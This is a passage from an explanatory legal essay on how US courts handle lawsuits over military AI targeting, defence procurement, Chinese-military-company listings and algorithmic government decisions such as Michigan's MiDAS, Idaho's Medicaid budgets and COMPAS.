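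The political question doctrine usually defeats the suits that get past standing. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), Palestinian families and the family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist crushed to death by an Israeli military bulldozer in Gaza, sued the bulldozer's manufacturer. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, so a ruling against Caterpillar would have called that aid into question.

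In *Defense for Children International–Palestine v. Biden* (2024), human rights groups and Palestinians asked a court to stop US military support for Israel's campaign in Gaza. They argued that the Genocide Convention imposed a legal duty, leaving the president no policy choice for judges to defer to. The trial judge found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide but dismissed the case. In July 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that the political question doctrine does not depend only on whether officials have a duty or discretion, and that it had "no manageable standards" for deciding how to support an ally at war.

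These cases would make it very hard to sue over the transfer of AI targeting software to an ally. The plaintiff would have to show that the ally used that software in a particular strike and would have acted differently without it. If the United States had paid for the software, the developer could cite *Corrie*. Courts in some other countries do review arms exports.

### The argument for deciding narrower questions

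The best answer to these rulings is that courts routinely decide whether officials have obeyed statutes. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a family sued because the State Department refused to follow a law that allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" listed on their passports as their birthplace. The lower courts called the dispute a political question, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed because a judge only had to interpret the statute and decide whether it was constitutional.

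Vladeck proposes a similar line for military cases. He argues that courts should stay out when officials had legal discretion to do what they did, even if they chose badly, but should decide the case when the plaintiff alleges that they broke a law. He thinks this would justify the dismissal of a suit by the widow of a Taiwanese fisherman whom the US Navy killed during an operation against pirates, because she had identified no specific legal limit that the Navy broke. It would not justify dismissing suits over torture, since no official has discretion to torture.

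The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling is a problem for this argument because the plaintiffs there did allege a specific legal duty. There is also a practical objection. In *The Power to (Not) Decide*, Dohrman (2026) argues that judges avoid disputes over the president's war powers partly because they lack military expertise and a mistaken order could get people killed. He suggests that Congress specify in advance what a court must order when it finds a violation, so that judges don't have to decide that themselves.

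A judge can tell from paperwork whether a weapon went through a required review before the military fielded it. But whether an officer was right to trust a system's confidence score is much closer to what the D.C. Circuit refused to decide in *Jaber*. The Senate committee's draft defence bill includes both a review requirement and a human-judgment standard, and courts are more likely to enforce the review requirement.

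### Why damages claims against the government mostly fail

A plaintiff who asks for money does not ask a judge to direct a war, which makes the claim look easier. But the government is immune from damages suits unless Congress consents. Congress gave a broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, then listed exceptions. Three of them matter here:

- Discretionary functions: nobody can recover for a policy judgment, even a careless one.
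- Combatant activities: the government is not liable for the military's combat operations in time of war.
- Foreign countries: the act does not cover injuries suffered abroad.

The third exception alone defeats nearly every claim over a strike on foreign soil.

Deaths at sea come under different statutes, and the newest strike case relies partly on one that covers wrongful deaths on the high seas. On 14 October 2025 a US missile killed six people on a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. In January 2026 the families of two Trinidadian men among the dead sued in federal court in Massachusetts, arguing that the killings took place outside any armed conflict, according to GBH's *Families of 2 men killed in boat strike sue Trump administration* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the White House says the president used "lawful authority" against "designated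 narcoterrorists". The Taiwanese widow also sued under maritime statutes and lost, partly because courts have read a discretionary-function exception into them.

Suing officials personally doesn't work much better. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from narcotics agents who had searched his home illegally, although no statute provided for it. The Court has not extended *Bivens* to a new kind of case since 1980, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it told judges not to do so if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide.

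Anwar al-Aulaqi's father encountered this rule when he sued again after the killing. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the political question argument, writing that war powers do not give the government "carte blanche" to deprive a citizen of life without judicial review. But she dismissed the case because *Bivens* did not cover it. *Feres v. United States* (1950) also bars American soldiers from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

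### Defences available to suppliers

Because the government is hard to sue, plaintiffs often sue its contractors, usually under state tort law. The contractors argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, the state law.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, a design the military had required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government. By contrast, the Court said, a manufacturer is still responsible for building an air conditioner safely if the government specifies only how much cooling it wants.

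Lower courts then created a much broader protection. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interrogators and interpreters. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that tort law does not apply to contractors who are integrated into combat activities under military command, even if they broke military rules. Other appeals courts adopted versions of this rule, known as battlefield preemption.

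The rule lasted until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up there, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army concluded that Fluor had violated the Army's instructions by letting the man take tools he did not need and walk around the base unescorted. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that Hencely could sue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law protects a contractor only when the conduct was really the military's own, and that the Army had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

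Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined, predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for clearing the bomber to work there. Lawyers would then question commanders about wartime decisions, and a jury would judge them. That is a plausible prediction, but the majority didn't think it justified a blanket ban on such suits. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) that the decision also overrides the tests used in the D.C. and Third Circuits, and noted that Congress could restore contractors' protection by statute. The decision lets Hencely continue his suit, but he has not won it.

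Foreign plaintiffs lost ground in 2026. Three Iraqis tortured at Abu Ghraib had sued CACI, the company that supplied interrogators, in 2008. Their state-law claims did not survive, which left claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. A jury awarded them $42 million in November 2024, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute for international-law violations, leaving only claims that correspond to a few eighteenth-century offences, including piracy. The Iraqis argued that CACI's conduct resembled piracy, but on 28 August 2026 the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument and ordered the case dismissed, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases,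 Part I* (2026).

### When an AI system proposes the wrong target

Suppose a company's software labels a school as a barracks, an officer approves the target and a missile hits it. Before April 2026, the company could probably have ended a lawsuit quickly by citing *Saleh* in courts that followed that decision. It now needs "a close link" between its conduct and a specific federal policy, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*.

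*Boyle* fits AI models awkwardly. The military may specify what a system should detect and how accurately, but nobody specifies the billions of numerical values inside the model that produce a given mistake. That looks more like the air conditioner than the escape hatch. The supplier's position improves if the military tested the model, chose the confidence threshold and accepted a known error rate. It also improves if the supplier warned the military. Anthropic has said publicly that its models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so it would meet that part of the test more easily than a supplier that had promised near-perfect accuracy.

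The officer's approval is probably the company's best defence. It can argue that the decision to strike was the military's own, and that no jury can decide whether the software caused the deaths without asking whether the officer should have relied on it. A judge might well accept this as preemption or as a political question, which *Hencely* did not abolish. So a rule requiring human approval of each strike, which many people support as a safeguard, would also make the supplier harder to sue. Batt (2026) argues in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* that officers in Iran were approving AI-generated targets without meaningful review. Proof of that would weaken the company's argument on causation, but the decision to strike would still be the military's, however careless.

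The claims most likely to survive resemble Hencely's, where the contractor broke its instructions. A company might, for example, install a different version of the model from the one the military had tested, or switch off a required check against a list of protected sites. The most promising plaintiff may be an American soldier injured by friendly fire, who cannot sue the government but has an ordinary state-law claim against the contractor. The Alien Tort Statute now offers little help to foreign civilians, who may have to sue under the law of the country where the strike happened.

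### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iran says 168 people died, including 123 children. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), US officials told *The New York Times* that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime by failing to check whether the building was a military target. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November, according to *Newsweek*.

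AI's part in the strike is disputed. The military's reported use of Maven in the campaign does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cited analyses that attributed the strike to outdated data and found that Claude apparently did not play a decisive role, contrary to early reports. Other press accounts cite US officials who blame both over-reliance on AI and old intelligence. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

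In late November, a court in Tehran began hearing a civil case over the strike in Iran, according to *Iran vows to 'neither forgive nor forget' as trial probes US massacre* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. It is less clear whether anyone has sued in the United States. Iran's vice president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said in November that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, and that some suits were on file while others were still being registered. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) without naming a court or a plaintiff. No independent confirmation of an American filing had surfaced by early December.

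Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026) reports an Iranian judicial official's claim that Iranian courts have issued more than $290 billion in judgments against the United States and that Iran has enforced some of them. American courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce such a judgment, and it will not change how the Pentagon selects targets.

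If Iran sued in an American court, it would face a 1978 Supreme Court statement that only governments at peace with the United States may sue there. That rule would not apply to the families, but the foreign-country exception would block a tort claim against the government, and *Jaber* would probably block a request for a declaration if they sued in Washington. Their remaining option would be to sue the suppliers. If the cause was an old entry in a military database, the error was the government's and a claim against Palantir would be weak. The claim would be stronger if Palantir's contract required it to keep the data current or to flag schools and it failed to do so. The families would need the contract and the military's investigation to find out, and the Pentagon controls access to both.

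## Suing over what the military buys

Courts are much more willing to review how the Pentagon buys a weapon than to judge strikes like those in *El-Shifa* and *Jaber*, because Congress has set detailed rules for purchases. Officials must research the market, publish what they want and score the bids by the criteria they announced. Before a big construction project, they must also study its environmental effects. A judge can check whether they did these things by reading the file, much of which is unclassified.

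These rules protect competing companies, public money and the environment. They contain very little about what the military may do with a product after buying it.

### How a bid protest works

A bid protest usually goes like this:

1. The agency publishes a solicitation, which describes what it wants and how it will choose a supplier. A company that objects to obvious flaws in those terms must protest before bids are due.
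2. The agency picks a winner. Losing bidders can ask for an explanation and then protest the choice.
3. The protester picks a forum: the agency itself, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is an arm of Congress, or the Court of Federal Claims. The GAO is cheaper and must decide within 100 days. A prompt protest there normally halts the contract automatically, though the agency can override the halt if the need is urgent.
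4. The protester shows that it is an "interested party", meaning that it bid or was about to, and that it had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's mistake.
5. The GAO or the judge reviews the agency's record. In court, the usual APA test applies, but the judge must also give "due regard" to national defence.
6. If the protester wins, the GAO recommends a fix, which agencies nearly always accept. The court can order the agency to stop and redo the competition, and the loser can appeal to the Federal Circuit.

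A successful protester usually gets another chance to compete, not the contract itself. In fiscal year 2024 the GAO upheld 16 percent of the protests it decided, but protesters got some relief in about half of all cases, mostly because the agency changed course before a decision.

### Palantir against the Army

In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a new version of its main system for processing intelligence from many kinds of sensor. It wanted one contractor to develop the system, a job worth $206 million (Wilson 2018, *Army Wrongly Ignored Palantir In $206M Deal, Fed. Circ. Says*). Palantir already sold software that it thought could do much of the work. It protested under a 1994 statute that requires agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before they pay for something new.

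GAO denied the protest, so Palantir sued. In November 2016 the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir and barred the Army from going ahead until it complied with the statute. The Federal Circuit affirmed in September 2018 (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, Justia, 2018).

Palantir had repeatedly told the Army that commercial products could do the job, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), but the Army's research seemed to cover only ways of developing a new system. The court also found no sign that the Army had considered adapting either a commercial product or its own requirements. A judge could see all this in the Army's records without deciding whether Palantir's software was good.

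After the ruling, which did not require the Army to buy from Palantir, the Army changed its approach, invited Palantir and Raytheon to compete with existing products, and chose Palantir in March 2019. The best-known successful protest over military data software therefore made it easier for the Pentagon to buy such software from technology companies, which anyone hoping to restrain military AI would probably count as a loss.

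The Federal Circuit has since narrowed the group of companies that can use the same statute. Percipient.ai sells AI software that analyses images. It accused the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, of letting its contractor CACI develop similar software without properly considering Percipient's product. Percipient had not bid on CACI's contract and did not claim that it could have performed all of it. In August 2025 the full court held that only an actual or prospective bidder on the contract counts as an interested party, so Percipient could not protest. A human rights group would not qualify either.

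### The JEDI cloud contract

In 2018 the Pentagon decided to move much of its computing, including AI work, to a single company's cloud. The contract, called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

Oracle protested before the Pentagon awarded the contract, partly because only one company would win it. In July 2019 a judge found that the Pentagon's legal justification for a single award was flawed, but Oracle still lost the case because it had failed a separate requirement and so could not have won the contract.

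Microsoft won the contract that October, and Amazon sued, alleging that President Donald Trump had pressed the Pentagon to reject it out of hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos. In February 2020 the judge ordered work on JEDI to stop because the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in evaluating Microsoft's price for one storage scenario, not because of Trump's alleged hostility. Amazon had to put up $42 million as security in case the order proved wrong. The Pentagon redid the evaluation and chose Microsoft again.

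In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claim about Trump, which made a long fight over evidence likely. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI that July, saying the contract no longer met its needs. In December 2022 it split a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

No court decided whether Trump had interfered. The Pentagon's inspector general could not settle the question either, because the White House limited what officials could say about their communications with it. The lawsuits delayed the Pentagon's main cloud project for years, but the military then got four suppliers instead of one. Nobody in the case was asking for less military computing, though a critic of military AI might welcome the delay.

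### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transactions", which are agreements for research, prototypes or follow-on production that Congress has exempted from most procurement law. The $200 million deal for AI prototypes that the Pentagon gave OpenAI in June 2025 was one. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give it a production deal without holding another competition. Congress wanted to attract technology companies that found ordinary contracting too slow.

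It is unclear who can hear a protest over one of these agreements. The GAO will consider whether the agency was allowed to use an other-transaction agreement, but not who should have won it. In 2018, for example, the GAO upheld Oracle's protest against an Army cloud deal, once valued at nearly $1 billion, because the Army had not met the conditions for moving from prototype to production.

The Court of Federal Claims can hear objections "in connection with a procurement", and its judges disagree about whether that phrase covers the agreements called "other transactions". In 2019 the court ruled that it could not hear SpaceX's complaint about rocket agreements. The case went to a district court in California, where SpaceX lost. In 2020 a district judge in Arizona decided that a helicopter maker's complaint belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

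The broadest ruling so far came from a dispute over a weapon meant to intercept hypersonic missiles. The Missile Defense Agency had been paying Raytheon and another company to develop it, and dropped Raytheon in 2024. In February 2025, the judge refused to dismiss Raytheon's protest and declared the court the "de facto forum" for protests over these agreements, according to Crowell & Moring's *CFC Rejects Government's “Narrow and Oversimplistic View” of Tucker Act Jurisdiction* (2025). Less than four months later, the same court ruled more narrowly in *Telesto* that jurisdiction depends on the agreement's principal purpose, as Williams and Levasseur explain in *Other Transaction Authority* (2025). McCarty still described the area as a "legal gray zone" in *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (2026).

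The law journal article *Saving Other Transaction Agreements from Bid Protest Review* (2024) argues that protests would bring back the red tape these agreements were meant to remove. The judge in the Raytheon case was more worried that the Pentagon could spend billions a year without court review. Both concerns are reasonable, but the judge's gets stronger as the Pentagon uses these agreements for systems it intends to field as well as for experiments. Even when a judge hears such a case, the court has fewer rules to enforce because most procurement regulations don't apply.

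### Environmental suits over weapons

People who don't sell to the Pentagon have had some success suing under environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before a major action that will significantly affect the environment. Neighbours of a weapons site can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) if the agency skips this step. NEPA only requires the study, so an agency that has done it properly can still choose the most damaging option.

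Secrecy can defeat these suits. In the late 1970s the Navy built bunkers on the Hawaiian island of Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons, but would not say whether it planned to store any there. A Catholic peace group and others sued for an impact statement that covered the risk of a nuclear accident. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy. It held that the Navy had to study the risk only if it was proposing to store nuclear weapons there. Because any such proposal was classified, no court could find out whether the Navy had complied. The Navy might have to write a statement for internal use, but the public would not see it.

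A suit over plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, went better because the government had announced its plan to make at least 30 pits a year at Los Alamos in New Mexico and at least 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Groups from both states and California sued in 2021. On 30 September 2024 Judge Mary Geiger Lewis ruled that the Department of Energy had violated NEPA by not properly considering alternatives to the two-site plan. She did not cancel the plan, but told the two sides to negotiate a remedy.

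The settlement, reached in January 2025, requires the government to complete a new nationwide impact statement within two and a half years, with public hearings. Until then, the government may not install classified equipment or bring nuclear material into the planned Savannah River plant. Most suits over weapons achieve less, but the settlement did not stop pit production at Los Alamos, and the government may keep the same plan after the study.

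Future plaintiffs will have a harder time because the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental impact statement must cover. For military AI, NEPA is most likely to matter when the Pentagon builds something, such as a data centre on a base. A suit might delay the data centre and force a study of its water and electricity use, but the judge would have no reason to ask what the AI models running there were for.

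### The lists of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon also keeps a public list of companies that it believes help China's military. Several have sued to get off the list, and their cases help show how carefully judges check the evidence behind a national security label.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list that would have barred Americans from investing in it, under an order President Trump had issued two months earlier. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Pentagon's evidence included a Chinese government award to Xiaomi's chief executive and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing that March, and in May he blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company. Both rulings were provisional, but the Pentagon soon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

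Congress had meanwhile created a new list, called the 1260H list after the section of the law that established it. Its criteria are broader than the earlier list's and have since been expanded. By June 2026 it had 188 entries, including Alibaba (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). The Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties.

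The first companies to challenge the new list did badly. In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI. He held that a company could belong on the list even if it did not supply China's defence industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

Both companies partly won on appeal in August 2026. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's finding that DJI received Chinese state support through a technology programme. But the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and it had blacked out its whole explanation for that conclusion in the public version of its report. Judge Friedman had pieced together a justification from other parts of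 the report and the government's legal arguments. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote for the appeals court that judges may not supply a reason the agency has not given. The court sent the case back so that the trial court could review the classified version.

Four days later, Garcia wrote the opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The court held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. The court was unconvinced by the Pentagon's argument that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to Beijing, particularly because Hesai was already on an earlier list.

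DJI had also complained that it got no warning, but it lost on that point because it argued on appeal only that the label had shut it out of its business, which is hard to believe of a company that dominates the world drone market. Hesai won on the point by arguing that a listed company automatically loses the right to compete for certain government contracts, and it didn't have to name a contract it wanted. AI companies that the Pentagon labels a threat should make the same argument. Hesai's victory was limited, though, because the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

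WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, did better because the Pentagon had misread its own sources. The Pentagon said in its report that a Chinese state fund owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, when the fund had actually put 5.32 percent of its money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that stake at about 0.001 percent of the company. The Pentagon also treated WuXi as a partner in medical studies for which it had only been listed as an outside laboratory. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg said that by the same logic the University of Michigan would be a Chinese military company. On 7 August he issued a preliminary injunction against the listing, under the test from *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 case about Navy sonar.

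Boasberg accepted that judicial review in this area is extremely deferential. He did not decide whether WuXi was a security risk, and wrote that the Pentagon could list it again if it described the evidence accurately. He also noted that the injunction did not require any agency to buy from WuXi. In November the Pentagon took the company off the list but reserved the right to put it back, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026).

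Alibaba has won a narrower ruling, about its lobbyists. The law also bars the Pentagon from hiring contractors whose lobbyists work for companies on the list, and Alibaba reportedly dismissed dozens of its lobbyists after it was added. On 26 October a judge temporarily stopped the government from enforcing that rule over Alibaba's lobbyists, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Alibaba remains on the list, and its lawsuit continues.

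These cases protect a company's reputation and its access to customers. They also suggest that judges will check the facts behind a security label even when they won't question the policy. That matters for American AI companies too, because the Pentagon put a similar label on Anthropic under different statutes.

### Limits on use in the contract itself

A supplier can also write a limit on use into its contract, such as a ban on letting a model choose targets without human approval. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over terms like this. Such a clause is closer to a legal limit on use than anything else here, but a court is unlikely to enforce it directly.

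If the Pentagon broke the clause, the supplier could normally sue only for money, because courts generally can't order the federal government to keep a contractual promise. Copyright law has the same limit: a company whose software the government uses without permission can sue only for compensation. The supplier would also need to know about the breach, which is unlikely if the military runs the model on classified networks. Even a supplier that knows what happened may be unable to prove it in open court, as General Dynamics found in its lawsuit over a cancelled stealth aircraft.

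A company's threat not to renew the contract is probably more effective than a threat to sue, at least until another company offers a comparable model without the clause. People outside the contract have even less power, because courts let them enforce a government contract only if the parties clearly intended to give them that right, and the Pentagon has no reason to agree to that in an AI contract.

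## Suing over automated decisions by civilian agencies and police

Outsiders have almost no way to enforce a clause in a Pentagon contract, but people have repeatedly won cases over software that cut their benefits, scored their work or led police to arrest them. They sue over what the government did to them, using law much older than the software. Their successful claims have been that the government denied them a fair procedure, acted arbitrarily, or searched or arrested them illegally.

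### The claims that work

The Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Property here includes welfare payments and a contracted teacher's interest in keeping the job. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments.

The judge then decides how much procedure the government owed. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, judges weigh:

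- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government

An algorithm's error rate is direct evidence of how likely a mistake is, so lawyers work hard to find it. The government usually owes people at least a notice that gives real reasons and a chance to contest them with someone who can change the result.

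Section 1983, an 1871 statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate the Constitution. If the plaintiffs win, a companion statute usually makes the government pay their lawyers. Neither statute covers federal officials, so plaintiffs suing them mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act or ask a judge to stop conduct that is unconstitutional or beyond an official's legal powers.

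Most states have their own version of the APA. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, and many had their hours cut. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and its lawyers found that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. But in 2018 a state judge struck down the system because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

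The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Face recognition produces a list of people who look similar to the person in an image, which falls far short of probable cause.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2016 the Houston school district relied heavily on "value-added" scores, statistical estimates of how much a teacher raised pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers over them. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a formula it kept secret even from the district. In 2012 the district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reported.

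Nobody could give an error rate for the teachers' scores because nobody outside SAS could recalculate them. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had also admitted that it would not correct one teacher's score, since that would mean recalculating everyone else's. Smith did not order SAS to publish its formula, because he thought the right remedy was to stop the district from using a secret formula to fire people.

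The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for policy. Federal judges in Tennessee had already upheld similar scores against such challenges, as Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) notes. A government wins on that point if it could reasonably have thought that a tool served a legitimate purpose, so a plaintiff suing over a bad algorithm is usually better off challenging the government's procedure than the algorithm's accuracy.

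The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to fire teachers over scores the teachers could not verify, to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss evaluations, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT, the union's national parent.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse unemployed people of fraud, often without any staff involvement. The system compared what people had reported with their employers' payroll records. If the two didn't match, it could spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, which made someone who had earned it all before losing the job appear to have worked while on benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they didn't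 answer. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93 percent involved no fraud. Accusations were wrong less often in roughly 31,000 further cases where staff had played some part, but about 44 percent were still wrong.

Michigan settled a federal suit in early 2017 and agreed to stop making fraud findings by computer alone. Compensation took much longer because the state argued that nobody could claim damages from it directly under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument 4 to 3 in July 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

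### Idaho's disability budgets, from the first letters to contempt

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year an assessor visits and fills in a form about what the person needs. For help with using the toilet, for example, the options run from "independent" to "total support". Software calculates an annual budget by starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived.

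In July 2011 Idaho sent people letters cutting their assistance budgets. The ACLU of Idaho, which sued with a private law firm in 2012, says the state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it. Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts because the letters listed factors that might have affected a budget without saying which ones had. He later extended the order to everyone in the programme, which restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the original order in 2015.

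The order also required the state to hand over the documents it had used to calculate budgets. The plaintiffs' lawyers could then examine how the state had built the software, and the results are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state had started with the records of 3,512 participants. It threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody, and others were incomplete or absurd, including one with a budget of $24 million. In the end the state's statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. (Winmill put the loss at 66 percent, which appears to leave out the first 1,300.)

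The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically valid sample. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones too, and the state's own analyst had found one region badly underrepresented. The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But its staff estimated that the software gave 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people, too little. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low, and had not updated the calculation every year as it knew it should. When staff had still reviewed disputed budgets by hand, they had raised 62 percent of those they reviewed, which does not mean that most budgets overall were wrong.

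In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the software was unreliable enough to violate due process. He also found the letters inadequate and held that participants needed someone suitable to help them challenge a cut. The state settled that year and promised a new system. Until it was ready, people could keep the budgets they had before the state began using the software, if those were higher.

The state missed its own 2019 target for finishing the new system, and then the court's deadline of June 2022. It had chosen an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The state could comply by agreeing on limited disclosure with the publisher, providing independent assessors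 who knew the manual and could testify, or picking another assessment, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt. He accepted that it had made serious efforts, but it had decided on its own to delay the new system instead of asking him for more time. He ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides and reports to the judge. Almost fourteen years after the letters, Idaho still had no new system.

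The early orders helped participants most. They stopped the cuts quickly and protected participants for years, but Winmill could not build a better formula himself. The case also shows why funding for lawyers matters. By 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had worked on it for four years, and Winmill awarded them $400,234 for that work alone.

### Why Eric Loomis lost

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

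Loomis argued that he could not challenge risk scores produced by a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It found that he could check the answers used to calculate the scores, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it anyway. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required the reports to warn judges about the secret formula and about studies suggesting that the scores overrate the risk from minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

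Some evidence supported the warning. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' rearrest rates differ.

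Loomis's case resembles Houston's in that the formula was secret and there was no way to recalculate the score. The main difference is that a judge decided Loomis's sentence and could explain it without the score. In Idaho, the software's figure was the budget unless somebody changed it. Governments defending AI systems therefore have a strong incentive to describe them as advisory.

### Police use of face recognition and prediction

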